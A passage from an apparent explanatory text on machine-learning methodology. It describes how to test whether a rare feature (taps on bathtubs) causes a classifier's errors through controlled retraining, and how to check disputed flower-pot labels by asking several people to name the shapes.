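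4. Count the taps in the training data, add taps to half of the training bathtubs that lack them, and retrain several networks from different random starts. Train a second group with boxes instead. If only the first group makes fewer errors on new bathtubs with taps, rarity was probably the cause.

The first three steps need no training. The last step takes more work, but Tan's feature-removal study shows that it is feasible. The last step also matters most in practice, because removing the tap could correct the label even if training on more examples with taps didn't help. An engineer who trusted the original diagnosis would then collect new bathtub examples without improving the classifier.

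Retraining the network wouldn't resolve the misclassification of flower pots, because Tan and Kotthaus consider both labels reasonable. The labels need checking instead. Several people could name the misclassified shapes without seeing the official answers. If many of them said "plant", the data set would need correcting before the network did.
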